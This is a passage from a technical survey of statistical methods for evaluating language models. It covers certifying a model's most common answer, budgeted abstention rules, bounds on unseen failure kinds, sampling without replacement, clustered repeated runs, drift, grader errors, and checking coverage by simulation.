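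In simulations with five distributions, CITE never certified a wrong target. On the distribution meant to resemble a language model's answers, it certified the correct target in 93% of repetitions within 512 samples, stopping after about 234 samples on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of repetitions, even with 2,048 samples. When two answers were nearly tied, or when the probability was spread very thinly across answers, no method certified a target often within the sample limits tested.

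Ota and colleagues then sampled two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics, science and emergency-medicine questions. On the medical questions, CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen's most common answers after about 12 samples on average. On the science questions, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified roughly twice as many answers as the Martingale Majority Certificate within 1,024 samples. When the experimenters deliberately named the runner-up as the target, the highest false-certification rate for any method was 5.2%, which was consistent with δ = 0.05 given the number of comparisons.

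### The most common answer can be wrong

These certificates are about which answer the model is most likely to give, not whether that answer is correct. If it is wrong, more samples only make the evaluator more certain that it is the most probable.

The most common answer can be wrong even when the model is usually right. Suppose a question has five acceptable answers, and the model gives each 16% of the time and one wrong answer 20% of the time. It is right in 80% of samples, but the wrong answer is the most common. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that in such cases the chance of a valid answer winning the vote falls exponentially with the number of samples. Counting "42" and "forty-two" separately could likewise make a wrong answer the most common, so the evaluator must decide how to group answers before sampling.

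A large lead is still some evidence that a question is easy. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that harder problems on a mathematics benchmark tended to have smaller leads relative to the noise. But measuring how often the most common answer is right requires labelled questions. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* uses them to estimate rates from 66.5% to 96.8%, depending on the model and benchmark.

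### Adding a budget and the option to refuse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, ask what a system should do when it has a fixed budget and the leading answers may be too close to separate. Their rule tracks the observed lead and subtracts an error margin of

2 · (√(2σ̂²c/n) + 7c/(3n)), with c = 2 log n + log(Kπ²/(3δ)),

where σ̂² is an estimated variance and K is a known upper limit on the number of answers. The 2 log n pays for a union bound over sample sizes. BARS therefore doesn't remove the need to limit k, at least in the version with a guarantee.

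If the observed lead minus the margin reaches a threshold (ten points by default), the rule samples until it gets a long enough run of identical answers, then returns the most common answer overall. If the lead is still too small when exploration ends, the rule checks whether a majority vote over the remaining budget would meet the target error rate. If it would, the rule uses the remaining budget and takes the vote. Otherwise, it returns no answer.

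Liu and colleagues prove that the rule answers wrongly with probability at most the target error rate plus δ. Their second guarantee bounds the probability of refusing a question that the budget could have settled by δ plus a correction term. This bound is not very informative, because they define the correction term as the probability of such a refusal while the error margin holds.

The guaranteed version needs many samples. The table compares when it can first establish a lead above ten points, with K = 10 and δ = 0.05, with when the runner-up test can do so for a target named in advance. Both columns assume that only two answers occur.

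| Shares of the two answers | BARS, guaranteed margin | Runner-up test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 21,800 | 203 |
| 70% and 30% | 1,960 | 49 |
| 90% and 10% | 199 | 11 |

BARS proves a stronger claim than the runner-up test, which shows only that the lead is above zero. But most of the difference comes from the width of the margin.

For their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues use a margin of two standard errors, which has no guarantee when the data are checked repeatedly. In simulations with a budget of 200 samples and a 40-point lead, this version answered 97% of the time after about 39 samples on average. With leads of five points or less, a majority vote over all 200 samples was wrong in 21% to 33% of cases, while BARS mostly gave no answer.

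Refusing to answer keeps the number of wrong answers low, but the answers that remain aren't necessarily reliable. In one simulation with a five-point lead, BARS answered in 14.7% of runs. Wrong answers made up only 3% of all runs, below the 5% target, but they were 23% of the answers a user would see.

On grade-school mathematics, the two-standard-error version used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and refused 18.8% of the questions. On harder problems it refused about half, and 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct. After a refusal, the operator can raise the budget, try another model or ask a person. An evaluator using the runner-up test can also refuse, by reporting "undecided" when the budget runs out, though BARS can sometimes refuse earlier.

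### How common an unseen failure can be

CITE's limit on unseen answers is useful even though certifying the most common answer does not require it. Suppose an evaluator has seen five kinds of failure in 1,000 runs and wants to claim that no sixth kind is common. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.30% for a single kind named in advance, but here the evaluator can't name the missing kind.

Let u_n be the solution of

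(1 − u)^n / u = δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every outcome still unseen after n runs has probability at most u_n, for all n at once. To prove this, take an outcome with probability p and let m be the first n for which u_n < p. The outcome can violate the bound only if it is still unseen after m runs, which has probability (1 − p)^m. By the definition of u_m, this is less than δp. Summing over all outcomes, the probability of any violation is at most δ, because the probabilities p sum to 1.

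At n = 1,000 the limit is 0.78%. Checking the results repeatedly does not loosen the limit here, because an outcome that has appeared can never become unseen again. An evaluator who wants to rule out any unseen kind of failure with a probability above 1% can calculate in advance that this takes 757 runs.

A single run may also show several kinds of failure. If the grader can attach at most s labels to a run, the label probabilities sum to at most s, and the same proof works with δ/s in place of δ. With up to three labels per run, the limit after 1,000 runs rises to 0.88%.

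Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this setting for a fixed n, assuming that the kinds occur independently of each other. If the evaluator has a complete list of M possible kinds, a union bound gives the limit log(M/δ)/n. Replacing M with K, the number still unseen, would be invalid because the data determine K. Colombi and colleagues instead replace M with

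Σ_j (1 − p̂_j)^b, with b about log n,

plus an allowance for sampling error. Here p̂_j is the share of runs that show kind j. Unseen kinds count fully in this sum and common ones hardly at all, so under mild conditions the limit is of order log(K/δ)/n.

The gain depends on how common the observed kinds are. Suppose the list has 200 kinds and 150 of them have appeared in 1,000 runs. If each of the 150 occurs in half the runs, the limit falls from 0.83% to about 0.71%. If each occurs in 1% of runs, which is more typical of failures, there is no gain.

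No valid method can improve on this order in general. Suppose K rare kinds each have probability q and all others occur in every run. The chance that at least one rare kind is missing after n runs is roughly K · exp(−nq), which exceeds δ when q is below log(K/δ)/n. A smaller limit would then fail with probability above δ for some such q.

Without a complete list of kinds or a maximum number per run, no limit fixed in advance can work, because there could be arbitrarily many moderately common kinds. For this case, Colombi and colleagues estimate the average number of kinds per run and obtain a limit of order (log n − log log n)/n, with a matching lower bound. They apply it to tumour mutations, where new variants keep appearing at a nearly constant rate with each additional patient. In the four cancers they show, the limit on how common any unseen variant can be is below 5% of patients, and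 for breast cancer it is close to 1%.

They also propose sampling until the limit falls below a chosen threshold. Their argument for this rule uses bounds that hold at a single n, so it does not cover limits that depend on the data. The limit u_n doesn't have this problem.

These limits apply to each unseen kind separately. A thousand unseen kinds with a probability of 0.05% each would account for half of all runs. To get a limit on their total probability, the evaluator can freeze the list of known kinds and make fresh runs, counting anything not on the list as a single outcome. If 500 fresh runs show nothing new, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.60% on the combined probability of all unlisted kinds.

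## When the samples are not independent draws from one distribution

The bounds so far assume that the next outcome has the same distribution p, whatever happened in earlier runs. Real evaluations often break this assumption, and depending on how, the usual interval can be wider than necessary, far too narrow, or centred on the wrong number.

### A fixed benchmark read without repetition

A benchmark is a finite list of N tasks, and evaluators usually run each task once. The tasks already run therefore affect the mix that remains: if they were easier than average, the rest are harder than average. The evaluator knows this from the design, although the counts don't show it. The ordinary bounds treat the results as a sample from an endless supply of tasks. As a result, after all 1,000 tasks of a 1,000-task benchmark, the two-outcome mixture still gives an interval 10.3 percentage points wide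 for a score that the evaluator knows exactly.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, solve this with the prior–posterior ratio. The unknown is now a list of whole numbers (N_1, …, N_k), the number of tasks in the benchmark that lead to each outcome. Before the first draw, the evaluator gives every possible list a prior weight, and after each draw they update the weights by Bayes' rule. For each candidate list, the ratio is

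R_n = prior weight / posterior weight,

and the confidence set keeps the candidates with R_n < 1/δ. By Bayes' rule, R_n is the same ratio of likelihoods as the sceptic's wealth in the mixture section, so Ville's inequality applies. (Strictly, the wealth is a supermartingale, because the sceptic keeps betting on outcomes that have run out.) With equal prior weights,

R_n = 1 / (C(n+k−1, k−1) · P(observed counts)).

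The formula is the same as before, except that P is now the probability of drawing these counts without replacement from the candidate benchmark. After the last task, P is 1 for the true benchmark and 0 for every other candidate, so the confidence set contains only the true benchmark. The table shows the interval for the completion rate after 700 completions in 1,000 tasks, at δ = 0.05.

| Tasks in the benchmark | Interval for the benchmark's completion rate |
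|---|---|
| No limit | 64.7% to 75.0% |
| 10,000 | 65.0% to 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 66.2% to 73.6% |
| 1,250 | 67.5% to 72.3% |
| 1,000 | exactly 70% |

The gain is negligible until the evaluator has read a substantial part of the list.

For a single look, Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, describe what replaces the KL divergence. The probability of a type is roughly exp(−nI), where

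I = KL(p̂_n‖p) + ((N−n)/n) · KL(p_rest‖p)

and p_rest is the distribution of outcomes among the unread tasks. The second term is there because the unread tasks have to make up the difference. If a benchmark of 2,000 tasks had the shares (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and the first 1,000 tasks gave (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the other 1,000 would need the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This raises the exponent per run from 0.0227 to 0.0438, so the evidence against the candidate nearly doubles.

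Ryu and Wornell's confidence set for this setting is not valid, although they call it "provably tighter" than the prior–posterior ratio. They start from the ordinary mixture wealth and replace the candidate p with the shares that the remaining tasks would have if p were correct. Those shares are right for the next draw, but the formula also uses them for every past draw. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the assistant completes one and fails the other. After the first draw, no task with that outcome remains, so the formula divides by zero, the wealth becomes infinite and the evaluator rejects the true p. The same thing happens in any benchmark with at least two different outcomes, at the latest when one task is left. If the formula instead uses the shares that applied at the time of each draw, it becomes the prior–posterior ratio. The 26% faster ranking in the urn simulation described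 earlier therefore came from a set without the stated coverage.

The guarantee for sampling without replacement holds only if the items are drawn in random order. Pilditch states the same requirement for optstop and notes that the evaluation framework it works with does not shuffle questions by default.

The interval also shrinks around the score from this one pass. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, a second pass over the same tasks would give a slightly different score.

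### Questions chosen to be informative

An evaluator can save runs by asking the questions whose answers are hardest to predict, but this biases the plain average. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in one half of a benchmark and 30% in the other, so its overall accuracy is 60%. If the evaluator takes 80% of the questions from the hard half, the observed accuracy settles at 42%. The evaluator can detect the bias by comparing the difficulty of the chosen questions with that of the whole list.

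The remedy is to choose questions at random with known probabilities and weight the answers accordingly. Let g_i be the predicted probability that the model answers question i correctly, ḡ the average prediction, and s_i the probability of choosing question i. If the answer scores x (1 or 0), the evaluator records

Φ = ḡ + (x − g_i)/(N·s_i).

When we average over the choice of question, s_i cancels and the second term becomes the true accuracy minus ḡ, so the expected value of Φ is the true accuracy, however bad the predictions are. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses this estimate with predictions based on the records of earlier models, and fixes the number of questions in advance.

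Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turn it into a confidence sequence. In their first method, the sceptic multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Φ − m) for each candidate accuracy m, as in the betting game for a single score. Their second method uses a likelihood ratio that compares the predictions with the closest set of question probabilities that average m. Both methods remain valid when the predictions are poor, but poor predictions slow the likelihood ratio more because its bets rely on them directly.

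To choose questions, Hsu and Shekhar look for the probabilities s_i that would make the wealth grow fastest against the two ends of the current interval. They compare this rule with uniform sampling and with two mixtures of rules. The tests use records of earlier models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Those models answered 26.0% correctly on average. Hsu and Shekhar also simulated five kinds of new model.

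| Simulated model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similar to the earlier models | 25.4% |
| Similar pattern of answers, but weaker | 16.2% |
| Similar pattern of answers, but much stronger | 94.4% |
| Different pattern of easy and hard questions | 41.9% |
| Hand-made mix of mostly easy questions | 83.0% |

They measured how many questions each rule needed before the interval was 5 to 15 percentage points wide. No rule was best for all five models, but uniform sampling with the betting method was competitive for all of them. The last three models, which differed most from the earlier ones, needed more questions. In a separate test where the sceptic knew the true probability for every question, betting did much worse with the growth-seeking rule than with uniform sampling.

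The limit on λ explains this. A question with a small s_i can produce a very large Φ, so the sceptic must bet small to avoid going into debt. For m = 0.5, the largest permitted bet is 0.67 with uniform sampling. It falls to 0.049 if some questions can have only a twentieth of the uniform probability, as in these experiments. Against a candidate five points from the truth, the best bet would be about 0.25 if Φ has a variance of 0.2, which the lower limit rules out.

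All these rules can pick the same question twice, so they lose the advantage of a finite list. To reach a width of ten points for a model with 83% accuracy on 500 questions, the two-outcome mixture needs about 720 uniform draws if questions can repeat, while the prior–posterior ratio needs about 300 if they can't. The method of Wang and colleagues, covered in the section on comparisons, uses predictions and also avoids repetition.

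### Many runs of the same prompt

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each and completes 700 of the 1,000 runs. If the assistant always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on others, the ten runs of a prompt give little more information than one run.

Let σ_b² be the variance of the success rate between prompts, and μ_w the average variance between runs of the same prompt. With R runs on each of m prompts, the variance of the overall average is

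(σ_b² + μ_w/R)/m.

The share ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w) is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It makes the variance 1 + (R−1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, attributes this factor to the survey statistician Kish.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ for language models that write code. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompt templates, and found values between 0.59 and 0.95 with a median of 0.744.

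At this median correlation, ten runs per prompt inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.744 = 7.7, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 130 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores this computes a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, when the correct value is 4.0. The ordinary 95% interval then contains the true rate for new prompts in only 52% of evaluations. The two-outcome mixture is wider and so misses less often, but it still misses in about 20% of evaluations even when checked only at run 1,000.

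| Design | Total runs | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 100 prompts, ten runs each | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 100 prompts, one run each | 100 | 4.6 points |

Nine extra runs per prompt lower the standard error by only 12%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model. They used a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more at settings that make answers more variable.

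Clustering is easy to see. If every run succeeded independently with probability 70%, all five runs of a prompt would agree for 17% of prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' data, all five runs agreed for about 80% of problems.

If the evaluator wants the result to apply to new prompts, each prompt should count as one observation. The average of its ten runs is a score between 0 and 1, and the betting interval for a single score applies to the 100 averages if the evaluator drew the prompts independently. In the example, this interval extends roughly 13 points on either side of 70%, compared with 5 for the naive mixture.

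For several outcomes, Ryu and Wornell extend their horse race to observations that are shares. If y_i is the share of a prompt's runs with outcome i, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by the sum over i of (stake on i) × y_i/p_i. This factor has an expected value of 1 if p is the true average.

If the result only has to describe these 100 prompts, the differences between them are no longer sampling error. With ten runs per prompt, the standard error is 0.7 points, half the naive value. To get an anytime-valid interval, the evaluator can pick one of the 100 prompts at random before every run. The runs are then independent draws from the average of the prompts' distributions, and all the earlier bounds apply.

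Questions about the same text passage form clusters too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a common correction, the clustered standard error, which adds to the variance estimate the products of deviations from the mean for questions in the same cluster. This method relies on a large-sample approximation, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on such approximations can fail in small evaluations. The betting interval on cluster averages has no minimum number of clusters, but it weights every cluster equally, whatever its size.

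### Drift in the model, the environment or the grader

A provider may update a model during an evaluation, a website that an agent uses may change, or a new version of the grading model may be stricter. There is then no single p to estimate. Let p_i be the distribution of run i given everything that happened before it, and let

p̄_n = (p_1 + … + p_n)/n

be the running average.

The direct L1 bound still holds for this average. The proof uses only the number of runs that fall in a set of outcomes, minus the sum over all runs of the probability, at the time of each run, that it would fall in that set. So with probability at least 1 − δ, p̂_n is within the bound of p̄_n at every n, even if the drift depends on earlier outcomes. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* uses the same argument for scores, because each draw changes the mean of the remaining scores.

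The exact KL set does not have this guarantee. Testing p̄_n with the mixture wealth applies the current average to every past run, the same mistake as in the invalid set for sampling without replacement. The KL set still works at a single n fixed in advance if the drift does not depend on the outcomes. The expected wealth of each bet is then a product of n factors whose average is 1, so it is at most 1.

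A bound on the running average does not bound the current rate. Suppose the assistant completes 80% of tasks for 500 runs, then 60% after an update. At run 1,000, the average is 70%, and the direct bound gives 63.9% to 76.1%, which excludes both the old rate and the new one.

The evaluator also can no longer keep the narrowest limits obtained so far, because the running average they bound changes. The lower limit at run 500 was 71.5%. Combining it with the upper limit at run 1,000 gives 71.5% to 76.1%, which excludes the true running average.

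If the observed shares follow these rates, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit cross at about run 1,540, which leaves the intersection empty. This reveals the drift, but more than 1,000 runs after the update. An evaluator who had planned to compare the first 500 runs with the later ones, as if they came from two different assistants, would have detected the drift after about 100 of the later runs.

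It therefore helps to record the time and model version of every run and to repeat a fixed set of tasks at intervals. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests in batches and did not know the order in which the provider processed them, so they could not test for drift over time.

### Grading errors

If the grader makes mistakes, p̂_n converges to the distribution of grades instead of the distribution of outcomes. Suppose an assistant completes 60% of its tasks, and the grader accepts every completed task but also a quarter of the failures. The graded completion rate is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70%. With typical data, the interval from the two-outcome mixture excludes the true rate of 60% after about 260 runs, and more runs only narrow it around 70%.

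*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction. Variation between items, prompts and repetitions shrinks as the evaluator collects more data within one design, but the effect of the scoring method does not.

Grading errors distort the estimated rates of rare outcomes most. If an assistant crashes in 0.1% of runs and the grader wrongly reports a crash in 1% of the others, the observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Automatic tests can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hidden tests in their experiment are not exhaustive, so an incorrect program can pass.

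The evaluator cannot detect the error from the grades alone and has to check a random sample of runs by a more reliable method, such as careful grading by hand. In the example, if 120 of 200 hand-graded runs are true completions, the two-outcome mixture gives an interval of 48% to 71%. This is much wider than the interval of 64.7% to 75.0% from 1,000 automatic grades, but it contains the true rate.

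The evaluator can also use the hand grades to correct the automatic ones. Suppose the automatic grader never rejects a completed task and 20 of the 200 checked runs are false acceptances. With error probability δ/2 for each interval, the graded completion rate is between 64.4% and 75.2%, and false acceptances make up between 4.0% and 19.4% of all runs. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a true completion rate between 45% and 71%, which is slightly wider than the interval from the hand grades alone. The automatic grades help only if the evaluator uses a sharper method that bets on the difference between the two grades, or if the grader makes fewer mistakes.

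### Checking coverage by simulation

Anyone can test a procedure by running it on simulated data with a known p:

```
misses = 0
repeat B times:
    start with no data
    for n = 1 to N:
        draw an outcome the way the evaluation draws it
        update the confidence set
        if the set excludes p:   misses = misses + 1, end this repetition
        if the rule says stop:   end this repetition
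report misses / B
```

The simulation has to check after every run whether the set contains p, because a set that excludes p at any point has failed, even if it includes p again later. It should also copy the real design, including the stopping rule, the order of the tasks and the number of runs per prompt. A second version without the stopping rule shows how often the set misses p at any point up to N. With a mixture, the check only requires tracking the wealth against the true p, which takes one multiplication per run.

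The guarantee has to hold for every p, so checking one value is not enough. A reasonable selection includes the shares the evaluator expects, a distribution with a very rare outcome, and one exactly at any limit the evaluation is meant to test.

The evaluator can simulate the clustered design above by drawing a success rate for each of the 100 prompts from a Beta(0.241, 0.103) distribution, which has a mean of 0.7 and gives ρ = 0.744. The naive mixture should then miss 0.7 in at least about 20% of repetitions.

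The estimated miss rate has a standard error of √(r(1−r)/B), where r is the true miss rate.

| Repetitions | Standard error if the true miss rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points |

Over 10,000 repetitions, a procedure that misses exactly 5% of the time averages 500 misses, with a standard deviation of 22. More than about 565 misses, three standard deviations above the average, is strong evidence of a fault. A valid confidence sequence will often produce far fewer than 500.

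Hsu and Shekhar checked the coverage of their methods with 50 repetitions in one experiment and 16 in the other, and attributed a few results below 95% to simulation error. That may be right, but 16 repetitions are too few to reliably detect low coverage. A procedure that misses 15% of the time has a 7% chance of no misses in 16 repetitions.

More repetitions would be worthwhile here because Hsu and Shekhar say that the algorithm they implemented is not valid in general. It tests only a grid of candidate accuracies and reports the range of those it does not reject, so it can exclude a true accuracy that lies between an end of that range and the next grid point. Extending the range by one grid step at each end would fix this whenever the full set of accuracies that the test would not reject is an interval containing at least one grid point.

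A simulation can reveal a fault in a bound but cannot prove that the bound is valid, and it would probably miss the fault in Mohandas's stitched formula.
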